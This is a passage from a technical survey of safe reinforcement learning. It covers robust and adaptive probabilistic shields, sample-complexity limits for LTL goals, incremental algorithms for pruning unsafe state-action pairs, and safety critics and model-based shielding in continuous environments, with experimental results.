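The experiments covered two variants of each of three problems: streaming media from a buffer, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. One rule for the bomb grid required at least a 99% probability that an agent that had met a bomb would, within ten steps, spend two successive steps with a medic. Leaving the coins out of the Pac-Man shield's model reduced it to 4,624 states.

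A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of each pair. The researchers then compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used the observed frequencies, and two used intervals, one with a known graph and the other with only a known minimum transition probability.

The shields based on frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and medium samples they frequently violated the safety threshold. Both kinds of robust shield met the threshold in every setting where they could be built. With few samples, they sometimes could not be built, for example in the variant of Pac-Man where the player can slip, because the intervals were so wide that no policy was certain to meet the threshold. With somewhat more data, the robust shields were much safer than necessary and earned lower rewards. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of the shield with the true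 probabilities.

The safety measurements are coarse, since each used 15 episodes and was averaged over three training runs, for a total of 45 episodes. A policy that was safe in only 97% of episodes would have about a one-in-four chance of completing all 45 without a violation, so the tests can't confirm a 99% safety threshold. The evidence that frequencies are unreliable is stronger, because violations did occur in that case.

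The tests also leave out the harm of collecting the data. The simulator could start in any state, and falls in it did no damage. Even if each of the 4,624 Pac-Man states had only one action, 20,000 samples per state-action pair would come to more than 92 million samples. The method suits designers who have a simulator or a large archive of records, but it doesn't provide a safe way for a robot without either to collect the data.

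### Which goals an agent can learn from finite data

A better estimator could reduce the number of samples, but every method has limits. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about sequences of events, such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the goal". They asked when an agent can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP, the required precision and the permitted error.

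They answer that this is possible if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning you can always tell after a fixed number of steps whether a run has met it. For example, "avoid F for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never enter F" isn't, because a run that has been safe so far can still enter F later.

The proof uses two worlds that look alike. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions, and both usually leave it where it is. One action leads to a good state with a small probability p, and the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. The worlds differ only in which action is which. An agent that keeps repeating one action will eventually end up in the good or the bad state for certain, so the choice matters a great deal. But until it has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

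ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, this is 45. For p = one in a million, it is 2.3 million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A simulator that can start in any state doesn't help.

Knowing a minimum transition probability removes the problem because it rules out very small values of p. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses such a minimum to identify the transition graph with a chosen confidence before learning a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, optimality in the limit, which the theorem doesn't exclude.

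Knowing the graph would settle the choice in this example, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose both actions can lead to either state, but one is nine times as likely to lead to the good state as to the bad one, and the other is nine times as likely to lead to the bad state as to the good one. The graph is then the same whichever action is better, so the agent still has to wait for a rare transition to learn which one is. Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm is consistent with this. It requires a known graph, according to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), and Yang and colleagues add that its guarantee also depends on how long the MDP takes to settle down, which is usually unknown.

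The theorem concerns nearly optimal policies, so it doesn't rule out safe ones or contradict the guarantees of robust shields. An agent with a closed safe set, for example, can stay in it forever without learning anything. In the two worlds with the same graph, a robust shield would have wide intervals for both actions and reject both, however long the agent waited without seeing a rare transition. Such a shield is safe with any amount of data, but no fixed amount ensures that it is useful. The alternative is to look only a limited number of steps ahead, which makes the goal finitary, but the shield can then miss later dangers.

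### Updating the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the case without a simulator that can start anywhere. The agent begins every episode in the same state, and its violations during data collection count. It knows the transition graph and looks a limited number of steps ahead. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far, and compute a shield that allows an action if the agent can then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, allow those within one percentage point of the safest.
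2. Let the agent train for 1,000 episodes with Q-learning. In 95% of its steps, it takes the best action that the shield allows. In the other 5%, it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
3. Add the new transitions to the counts and return to step 1.

The study compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. The first, MAP, gives a single estimate for each transition and initially assumes that all possible next states are equally likely. In the experiments, this assumption had so much weight that the estimated risk of falling would still be 11.7% after 59 jumps without a fall. In one environment, the agent using MAP hardly ever left the area around its starting state. The second, PAC, uses Hoeffding intervals.

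The third and default method, LUI, starts with a wide interval and narrows it quickly. If the interval initially runs from almost 0 to 1, its upper end for the jump falls to 10/69, or 14.5%, after 59 tries without a fall. Its width after n tries is about 10/(10 + n), as long as the data are consistent with the interval. Random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the interval soon becomes too narrow to be reliable. After 1,000 tries of "right" in s3, which fails half the time, the interval is about one percentage point wide and misses the true probability roughly 73% of the time. Of the three methods, only PAC has a statistical guarantee, so a robust shield based on LUI isn't robust in the strict sense.

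### Robust shields that were not safer

The researchers tested 21 configurations in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. In most environments, the default adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. The benefit was largest in "gravity", where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 on average but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. It earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes with the true probabilities, and earned 8.27 and was unsafe in 3.9% with the default adaptive shield.

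Robust shields didn't always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. In "aircraft", where the agent must keep its distance from another plane, the default robust shield ended with 8.3% unsafe episodes, above the 5% it allowed per decision. The researchers explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and gathers data on it. The estimates for that route become precise while those for the alternatives stay imprecise, so the shield keeps the agent on the route, even if a safer one exists.

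A variant of the running example shows how this happens. Suppose the graph lists a fall as a possible result of walking from s4, although walking there almost never causes one. The agent has fallen in 5 of 100 jumps and in none of 5 walks. With Hoeffding intervals and a total error of 5%, the worst-case risk of a fall is 22% for jumping and 77% for walking. Neither meets the limit, so the shield allows only jumping, which has the lower worst-case risk.

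### Exploring blocked actions

In this situation, the agent can only learn that walking is safe from the random steps that ignore the shield. Half of its random choices at s4 are jumps, so it walks on 2.5% of its visits there. At that rate, the shield first allows walking after about 23,000 visits and more than 1,100 falls.

When the researchers restricted random exploration to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. In "gravity" and in "antlion", where the agent has to get around a predator, this kept it from finding more rewarding routes. Elsewhere, the restriction sometimes had little effect on the reward because the first route was good enough.

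Random exploration causes violations during training even when the shield is right. If the shield correctly limits the agent to walking, the agent will still jump about 250 times in 10,000 visits to s4 and fall about 12 times. The final policy no longer takes these random steps, but an agent that may never exceed its risk limit, even during training, can't use this kind of exploration.

### How far ahead and how often

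In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but can end in an unsafe state. With shield horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, because the shield detected the danger only after the agent could no longer change roads. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

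The effect was gradual in "gravity", where the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a horizon of 6 steps to 4.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In the other three environments, a longer horizon made little difference to safety. A designer therefore has to know roughly how long a mistake can take to cause harm, which is hard to learn from data without causing that harm.

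The best time between updates also depended on the environment. Each cell gives the average reward of the final policy and its share of unsafe episodes:

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
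| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the agent less safe in "aircraft" and safer in "gravity". Each update can change which actions the agent may take, so it has to adapt its policy to what is in effect a new environment. In three of the environments, its reward dropped temporarily after an update. Updating the estimates and the shield also takes more computation than any other part of the method, which recomputes the shield from scratch each time, even if only a few counts have changed.

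## The cost of keeping a pruned model consistent (1993 to 2026)

A single observation usually affects a small part of the model, so an agent could avoid most of the work of recomputing a shield by updating only that part. But it is hard to know how far the effects of a change reach. If an update stops too early, the agent plans with parts of the model that contradict each other.

### What one change affects

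Suppose the agent in the running example has already deleted "left" in s3 and has just fallen after going right. It deletes "right" too, which leaves s3 without actions. Two other entries in the model are now wrong. The list of permitted pairs still contains "on", which always leads to s3, and the planner still values s3 at 10, the reward it had predicted.

If the agent corrects neither, it compares 10 for the shortcut with 6 for the detour and heads for s3 in every run. It has no permitted action there, so every run ends without a reward. This mistake is easy to make because a planner normally sets the value of a state to the highest value among its actions, and a program that skips states without actions leaves the old value in place. Setting the value to zero works here, but not if every step has a negative reward, because zero may then be the highest value in the model. Deleting every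 state-action pair that can lead to the dead-end state is safer, because the planner then never uses that state's value.

Discovering a transition has similar effects. When "back" leads to s3 for the first time, the agent must check whether s3 is a dead end. If it is, the agent deletes "back" and checks s2. If it isn't, the agent stores the transition for later. The discovery also changes the estimated probabilities for "back", which can change the value of every state from which the agent can reach s2.

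### When data only add transitions

Many agents start with an empty record and add each transition when they first see it. Extra transitions can only make more pairs unsafe, so the agent never has to restore a deleted pair.

This allows the agent to keep the counters and lists of the one-pass algorithm between updates. When it first sees action a in state s lead to state t, it does one of three things:

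- If it has already deleted the pair, it does nothing.
- If t is a violation or a dead end, it deletes the pair and subtracts one from the counter of s. If the counter reaches zero, it continues with the pairs that can lead to s.
- Otherwise, it adds the pair to the list of pairs that can lead to t.

The agent processes each transition once when it appears, and at most once more if the state it leads to later becomes a dead end. If the final graph has m transitions, all updates together take at most 2m steps, however long the agent learns. Seeing a known transition again requires only a lookup. Recomputing the unsafe set after every discovery would take 1 + 2 + … + m steps, or about m²/2. For a million transitions, that is about 500 billion steps instead of at most 2 million.

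A single update can still be slow. If the last state in a chain of 10,000 becomes a dead end, the agent may have to delete the whole chain before it can safely act again. The linear bound limits only the total time across all updates, so it doesn't help a robot that must choose an action every tenth of a second.

### When pairs can come back

Data can also rule transitions out. If a designer starts with a graph of every conceivable outcome and the minimum transition probability is known, the agent can exclude some outcomes that have not occurred after enough tries. Correcting a sensor's false alarm has the same effect. The unsafe set then shrinks, and the agent can restore some of the state-action pairs it had pruned.

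The obvious method is to run the deletion rules backwards. The agent restores a pair when all its possible next states are safe, and it counts a state as safe again when one of its pairs is safe. This works in the running example. Suppose the agent learns that "back" never leads to s3. The detour has kept s1 safe, so the agent restores "back". That makes s2 safe again, so the agent restores the shortcut.

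Without the detour, the method fails. In that case, the agent has deleted every action in s1, s2 and s3. Once it knows that "back" always returns to s1, the loop between s1 and s2 is harmless. But the agent restores "back" only if s1 is safe, and it restores the shortcut only if s2 is safe. Each action can be restored only after the other, so the agent restores neither.

This error makes the agent lose safe options, though it never restores an unsafe pair. To find the largest safe set, the agent has to temporarily assume that the doubtful states are safe and rerun the deletion algorithm on them. It can find these states by working backwards from s2 through deleted pairs, which in the worst case covers the whole graph at every update.

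### Counting the steps to a violation

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2011), in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, avoid starting again by storing a number for each state. For pruning, these can be the numbers from the proof for known models, which satisfy N(F) = 0 and, for every dead end s,

N(s) = 1 + max min N(s′),

where the maximum is over the actions in s and the minimum is over the possible next states s′ of each action. Safe states have an infinite number. N(s) is the number of steps an opponent would need to force a violation if it chose every outcome and the agent delayed the violation as long as possible.

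Ruling out a transition removes a candidate from one of the minimums, so the numbers can only rise. The agent can therefore start from the old numbers and raise any that are now too low. A dead end's number cannot exceed the count of states other than F, so any state whose number passes this limit is safe.

In the example without the detour, s3 has number 1, s2 has 2 and s1 has 3. When the agent rules out the transition from "back" to s3, the number of s2 rises to 4, then s1 rises to 5, then s2 rises again to 6. The example has six states, so the limit is 5 and s2 is safe, which makes s1 safe too. Previously, neither state could be marked safe until the other was. Now each increase in one state's number raises the other's, until one exceeds the limit.

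With n states, each state's number rises at most about n times, and each rise requires checking the transitions into and out of that state. All updates together therefore take time of order nm, which averages to order n per change over m changes. Chatterjee and Henzinger prove this bound for a more general game, in which one player tries to reach a target again and again.

For ordinary pruning, the bound nm is only a modest improvement on recomputing the unsafe set after every change. Each recomputation takes time linear in m, so m changes take order m². This is larger than nm by a factor of m/n, the average number of transitions per state, which is two in the running example. Updates may be much faster in practice if most changes affect few numbers. The bound holds only if all changes go in the same direction. If some data add transitions while others rule them out, numbers may have to fall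 as well as rise, and the old numbers are no longer a valid starting point.

### Why a way back costs more

SafeMDP and ASE also require a return path. To find the states from which it can get home with probability one, an agent starts with all states and searches backward from home for those that can reach it. It removes the rest, along with any state-action pair that could lead to them. These removals may cut routes that other states depended on, so the agent has to search again. Each search takes time linear in m, and the agent may need up to n searches if each one removes only a single state.

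Chance is harder to handle here than a hostile opponent. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* gives the best times known in 2018 for deciding whether an agent can reach a target, which were linear in m for ordinary graphs and for games against an opponent, but of order m × n^(2/3) for MDPs. Against an opponent, one search outwards from the target is enough, because an action helps only if every outcome brings the agent closer. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent can also succeed by retrying an action, so the search must find these loops and check that no failure leads somewhere with no way back.

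The requirement takes longer to check if the agent must be able to reach each of k places, such as charging stations. In an ordinary graph, a single linear-time computation can check them all. For MDPs, the paper shows that, under widely believed conjectures, no algorithm can be substantially faster than checking the places one by one, which takes about k × m time.

If the agent must be able to travel freely within its safe set, it needs an end component. This is a set of states and state-action pairs in which no pair can lead outside the set and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one. ASE's initial safe set has this property. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) describes the basic algorithm for finding the largest end components. The algorithm splits the graph into groups of states that can all reach one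 another, then removes the pairs that can lead out of a group. It repeats both steps on what remains until there are no such pairs left.

Suppose a run that reaches G continues in s1. The algorithm then starts with every state except F in one group. It removes left, right and jump because they can lead to F. This cuts s3 off from the other states, so the algorithm also removes "on" and "back", and then the shortcut. The remaining end component consists of s1, s4 and G, with the detour and walking. Ordinary pruning keeps the same two pairs.

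Splitting the graph up to n times takes time of order nm. Chatterjee and Henzinger reduce this to n² by searching sparse versions of the graph first. Version i includes only the transitions of states that have at most 2^i of them. If a group is first found in version i, at least one of its states has more than 2^(i−1) transitions, all leading to states in the group, so the group contains at least 2^(i−1) states. The search so far has taken time of order n × 2^i, which is a small multiple of n for each state found. Since the algorithm removes the states it finds, the total time is of order n².

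*Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) gives randomized algorithms with close to linear expected time for reaching a target with probability one, finding end components, and keeping the components up to date as the agent loses actions. The previous bound on the total time for the last task was of order nm. The deletions must not depend on the algorithm's random choices. An agent can meet this condition by using only the components themselves, in a fixed order, because the correct components don't depend on those choices.

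The "close to linear" bound includes a factor of about log⁴ n, which is about 160,000 for a million states with logarithms to base 2. The older bound for a single computation has a factor of n^(2/3), which is only 10,000 at that size. For a long series of deletions, the old factor is n, or a million, so the new bound is only about six times better. These comparisons ignore constant factors, so they don't predict running times, but they suggest that the advantage is mainly theoretical for models of this size.

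Programs for very large models often operate on whole sets of states instead of individual states. The classical algorithm for finding end components needs up to about n² of these set operations for a model with n states. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster algorithm, and *INTERLEAVE* (2025) presents another.

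### Values that support each other

Old values can support each other, as deleted states can. Suppose "back" has returned to s1 in all 29 tries, so the agent's model predicts that it always will. The agent has also deleted "on", so it can only move back and forth between s1 and s2 or take the detour. If s1 and s2 both still have the value 10, the two values are consistent, because the shortcut and "back" each lead to a state worth 10. A planner that corrects only values inconsistent with those of the next states changes neither, and the agent goes round the loop forever without earning anything.

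Discounting removes the error slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update lowers one of the two values by 1%, so the detour looks better only after about 50 updates. Planning from scratch for a fixed number of steps avoids the problem, because the planner counts only rewards that the agent can reach.

Prioritised sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, updates the most important values first. When the value of a state changes, the agent queues the state-action pairs that can lead to it. Each pair's priority is the size of the change multiplied by the probability of the transition. Between real actions, the agent works through as much of the queue as time allows, starting with the highest priority. If the value of s3 falls from 10 to 0, "on" gets a priority of 10 and "back" a priority of 1.

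This order works well for rewards, because small errors in value rarely change the best plan, but not for deletions. If "back" led to s3 only once in a million tries, its priority would be 0.00001 and the agent might never process it, even though the probability-one requirement would still rule the pair out. An agent can use the priority queue for values and process every deletion immediately.

The agent can also plan less often. R-max makes a new plan only when a pair becomes known, which happens at most eight times in the running example. Deletions add at most six more plans. With eight pairs, UCRL2's doubling rule leads to only about 160 plans in a million steps. The values are out of date between plans, but this reduces reward, not safety, as long as the agent checks each action against the current list of deletions.

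In an interval MDP, the agent must find the worst distribution each time it updates the risk of a state-action pair, which requires sorting the possible next states by risk. With b next states, the update takes time of order b log b instead of b. The extra time is small compared with the time it takes to go through the whole model repeatedly until the risks settle.

Starting from the old risks can reduce the number of passes. If every new interval lies inside the old one, the worst-case risks can only fall, so the agent can stop updating whenever it has to act without underestimating them. New intervals can extend outside the old ones because the observed frequencies move. The agent can keep only the overlap of all intervals so far, but the permitted error must then cover every interval it has ever used. If an action becomes unavailable, the risks can rise, and the old ones may be too low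 to be safe.

Loops are a problem here too, because two harmless states that lead only to each other can both keep a risk of 1, since each value is consistent with the other. The agent therefore has to run the pruning algorithm first and set the risk to zero wherever it can avoid a violation with certainty.

### Reusing a solution as data arrive

*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) applies rising numbers to a robot that is still learning how it moves. The robot has to visit a goal area again and again, with probability one, while avoiding obstacles, so it always needs a way back to the goal.

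They divide the space into cells. For each cell and control input, they record which cells the robot might reach, and which cells it is certain to reach eventually if it keeps using that input from that cell. The designer supplies a limit L on how fast the effect of an input can change with position, and bounds l and h on the random noise. In one dimension, suppose the robot has used an input at positions xᵢ and arrived at positions yᵢ. Without noise, the same input at position x would take it to a point between

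max (yᵢ − L|xᵢ − x|) − h and min (yᵢ + L|xᵢ − x|) − l,

where the maximum and minimum are over all samples. Another sample can raise the lower limit or reduce the upper one, but never the reverse. The list of cells the robot might reach therefore only shrinks, and the list of cells it is certain to reach only grows. Once the robot can complete its task from some cell, more data never change that, so the method can start each update from the old solution.

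This works only while L and the noise bounds are correct and the task stays the same. If someone added an obstacle to the room, or the designer had to raise L, some cells could lose their status and the program would have to solve the problem from scratch.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot collected data in five rooms, one after another. Each update took between 12 and 19 seconds, compared with 79 to 173 seconds for a full recomputation, so updating was 5 to 14 times faster. A further experiment had data missing in 5 to 75 randomly chosen regions, and the game graphs had between 328,000 and 1.2 million states. These are five of its 15 configurations:

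| Grid | Regions with little data | Update | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 5 | 0.09 s | 40 s |
| 25 × 25 | 25 | 36 s | 40 s |
| 35 × 35 | 40 | 0.22 s | 121 s |
| 35 × 35 | 50 | 373 s | 122 s |
| 45 × 45 | 75 | 0.42 s | 256 s |

Updating was at least 400 times faster than starting again in 12 of the 15 configurations. It saved little time in two and took three times as long in one, probably because a state's number sometimes has to rise in small steps. In a 35-by-35 grid, it may have to rise more than 1,200 times before it passes the limit. Sağlam and colleagues avoid this for the first solution by computing it with a conventional solver and converting the result into numbers. This took up to about one and a half times as long as a full recomputation, but one typical update makes up for the extra time.

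### Repairing a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many runs from the current situation and arranges them in a tree, instead of storing values for a whole model. Each action's value is the average return of the runs that used it. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) uses this method for robots that cannot observe their exact position. The planner represents the robot's uncertainty with 500 possible positions. It deletes an action as soon as a simulation shows that the probability of being safe afterwards could fall below a threshold δ.

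Deleting the action doesn't remove its effect on the averages higher up in the tree. The planner therefore stores the number of visits n and the sum of returns S for each situation. If it deletes an action that it has tried n(a) times with an average return of Q(a), it subtracts the action's share:

S ← S − n(a)Q(a), n ← n − n(a).

It then corrects the average one level higher and continues up to the root. The number of corrections depends on the depth of the tree, not on its total size.

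Suppose the planner in the running example has simulated ten successful jumps from s4, each worth 6, and five walks, each worth 4. The average for s4 is 80/15, or about 5.3. The next simulated jump ends in a fall, so the planner deletes the jump and subtracts 60 from the sum and 10 from the number of visits. The corrected average is 20/5 = 4. If s1 also offered a safe route worth 5, a planner that skipped this correction would choose the detour and earn only 4.

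Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with one that penalizes danger but leaves dangerous actions in the tree. In a task with a cliff and a pit, and only 15 simulated runs per decision, their planner had no collisions in 70 trials, while the other had 16. Their planner's average reward was lower (−115 versus −76) because the safe routes took longer or earned less. Its true collision rate could still be as high as about 4%, given only 70 trials.

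Leftover values can make a planner too cautious, or not cautious enough. In a robot vacuum cleaner task, one planner deleted dangerous actions from its tree and another kept them. Neither had a collision, but the planner that kept them never reached the goal. It moved as far from the forbidden area as it could, because the dangerous actions it had simulated lowered the averages of everything nearby. Its average reward was −46,500, compared with −28,086 for the planner that deleted them.

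The safety guarantee covers only the outcomes the planner has simulated, and it applies to each step separately. In a mapping task with δ = 0.8, 40% of runs ended in a collision. In another version of that task, the planner deleted every action, including standing still, because some of the robot's possible positions were already inside obstacles. Removing those positions before each step solved the problem. They could be ruled out because a robot that is still running cannot have crashed.

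### Which updates can wait

If an agent deletes an unsafe pair late, it may cause more violations in the meantime, whereas restoring a pair late only reduces its reward. The agent can therefore delete unsafe pairs immediately and restore pairs only during occasional full recomputations. Between recomputations, its unsafe set only grows, so it can use the simple counter method even if the data both add and rule out transitions.

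The table compares the options for ordinary pruning. The amounts of computation are averages over a long series of changes and leave out constant factors. "Exact" means the agent has deleted every pair that is unsafe according to its recorded graph, and no others.

| Method | Cost per change | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation after every change | m | Exact |
| Full recomputation after every k changes | m/k | Exact only after each recomputation; known dangers may stay in the model until then |
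| Counters, if data only add transitions | constant | Exact |
| Local restoration, if data only rule out transitions | constant | Safe, but may never restore harmless loops |
| Rising numbers, if data only rule out transitions | up to n | Exact |
| Immediate deletion, with full recomputation after every k changes | m/k plus a constant | Safe at all times, but may restore pairs late |

Computing time alone doesn't determine the best k, since more frequent updates of the adaptive shield made some agents safer and others less safe.

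## Large and continuous state spaces (2017 to 2026)

A table of pruned state-action pairs is useful only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot that steers by a 64-by-64-pixel colour image receives 12,288 numbers at every step and will almost never see exactly the same image twice. If it prunes an action only for the image it saw when it crashed, that pruning will almost never apply again.

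Castellano and colleagues divided the states into cells, which works only when states have few dimensions. An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, observes 11 numbers, and splitting each into 20 ranges gives about 200 trillion cells. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note that a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues for continuous systems still relied on cells and needed a manual reset after every step.

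Later methods replace the table with one or more of these:

| Substitute | What replaces deletion | How danger spreads backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | The agent rejects actions with a high estimated risk | Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state |
| Look-ahead | The agent rejects actions or policies that fail in simulated runs | A violation late in a simulated run counts against the first action |
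| Backup policy | A cautious policy takes over while it can still keep the agent safe | The agent checks what the backup policy could still do after each action |

None of these methods offers the certainty of pruning a known graph. Assuming a minimum transition probability doesn't help, because in a continuous space each exact next state usually has probability zero. The proofs instead assume regularity, a known limit on how much can change between similar states and actions. SafeMDP assumed such a limit for safety values, and the newer methods assume one for the dynamics, or how the system moves.

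### Critics that estimate future risk

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in a violation. It works much like the second value function of Fatemi and colleagues. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimize risk chooses the action instead.

The estimated risk of an action depends on which policy the agent is expected to follow afterwards. In Recovery RL, an earlier method, the critic estimates the risk if the agent continues with its task policy, which selects actions to earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* argues that an untrained task policy makes too many states look dangerous, and compares this to a learner driver who runs off narrow roads and concludes that nobody can drive on them. Its critic estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the current action.

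Suppose the task policy in the running example always jumps in s4. The first critic estimates the risk of the detour at 5%, while the second estimates it at zero because the recovery policy would walk there. With a threshold of 2%, only the second critic allows the detour.

The paper proves that the method avoids all dead-end states in a deterministic environment if the critic is exact and every dead-end state leads to failure within H steps. With a discount factor γ, the critic's estimate is then at least γᴴ for actions that lead to dead-end states and zero for actions that lead to safe states, so a threshold of γᴴ separates them. This threshold is about 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and H = 100. In a stochastic environment, it would allow an action that fails immediately 30% of the time, so the paper recommends a lower threshold.

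Both networks learn from two million recorded transitions before the agent starts its task. Half come from training an agent without safety limits and half from random actions. To focus on dangerous situations, the researchers kept only the last 100 transitions before each violation. If the two million were counted after this selection, the records contain at least 20,000 violations. The networks don't change after this training, so later violations don't improve the critic.

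The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals while avoiding forbidden areas. Each cell gives the number of violations during training, followed by the final average reward:

| Task | No safety method | Recovery RL | Dead-end avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642; 2.8 | 311; 2.8 | 119; 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330; 17.4 | 92; 7.5 | 86; 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375; 12.6 | 408; 1.2 | 236; 14.1 |
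| CarGoal1 | 14,850; 16.7 | 1,006; 1.8 | 786; 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450; 17.0 | 546; 7.0 | 706; 7.0 |

Changing the critic's assumption had little effect on safety in some tasks but often greatly increased the reward. The violation counts exclude violations in the recorded data, so the method mainly suits designers who already have records of failures or can produce them in a simulator.

### Simulating the next 30 steps

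Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine a critic with look-ahead. Their agent learns a world model, a group of neural networks that compress the images seen so far into a short list of numbers and predict how this list will change. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 runs of 15 steps, each starting with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
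2. It uses a safety critic to estimate what would happen afterwards, which extends the horizon to 30 steps.
3. It allows the action if at least 99% of the runs look safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action.

The target is a 90% chance of staying safe for 30 steps, and the other nine percentage points are a margin for error. If the model were perfect, 512 runs would keep the estimate within this margin with 99.95% confidence. For a learned model, the paper's theorem gives only about 75% confidence. It also requires the predicted probability of any event at the next step to be within 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the true probability in every state.

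That condition is hard to meet. By the paper's formula for small models, the agent must try an action with four possible next states about nine million times in a single state to reach this accuracy with 95% confidence. The experiments used ten million steps in total. The theorem also does not cover the backup policy, which the agent has to learn from scratch. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training.

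They tested the shield on five Atari games. It reduced violations during training by 97% in KungFuMaster (from 427,476 to 10,936) and by 45% in Seaquest, but by only 21% in Enduro, compared with the same learner without a shield. In Enduro, a model-free agent without a shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each agent trained only once per game, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

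The shield didn't noticeably lower the best scores, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that safety and reward were well aligned in these games. They are less well aligned in Safety Gym, where the best route to a goal can cross a forbidden area. A follow-up study, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), found that rewards in Safety Gym varied widely between runs. The researchers suspect that the task policy kept heading for the forbidden area while the shield kept braking.

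To prevent this, they trained the task policy with a penalty for predicted violations. These are averages over five runs, compared with a learner that had an adjustable penalty but no shield:

| Task | Violations with shield | Violations without | Reward with shield | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
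| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield roughly halved the violations, but thousands remained. In runs on PointGoal1 that were ten times as long, the agent with this simple penalty appeared to become unstable, while two penalties that were more complex gave steadier results.

A single model can also be wrong without any warning. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the same thing. For each future step, each network predicts a region that should contain the robot. A program then changes the proposed action as little as possible so that every network's regions stay within the safety limits and end where a backup controller can take over.

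Gronauer and colleagues assume that the ensemble's predictions cover the robot's real movements. They call this a very strong assumption, because the networks are accurate only where they have data. Their method led to fewer violations than comparable methods, and to none when they also gave it a rough model of the system.

### Rejecting whole policies

An agent can also prune policies instead of actions. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), the agent keeps a set of plausible models of its environment and uses a policy π only if

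max J(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the budget. As data arrive, the set of plausible models shrinks and more policies pass the test.

An agent that only pursues reward might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe. The ActSafe agent therefore spends its first episodes on safe policies that visit the states it is most uncertain about, and pursues reward only afterwards.

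As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the agent ends up close to the best policy it can reach by expanding its safe set. The proof requires at least one safe policy to start with and a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are. If this bound is too low, the set of plausible models can exclude the true one, and an unsafe policy can pass the test. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more.

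With Gaussian processes as models, the agent learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart in ten episodes each, without any violations. A version that ignored uncertainty and planned with only the average prediction did cause violations.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks. Because untrained networks can't predict danger, the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of its total, without having to be safe. Afterwards, its costs were much lower than those of the other methods, though it exceeded the budget once in a harder task with rare rewards.

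### Learning without a reset

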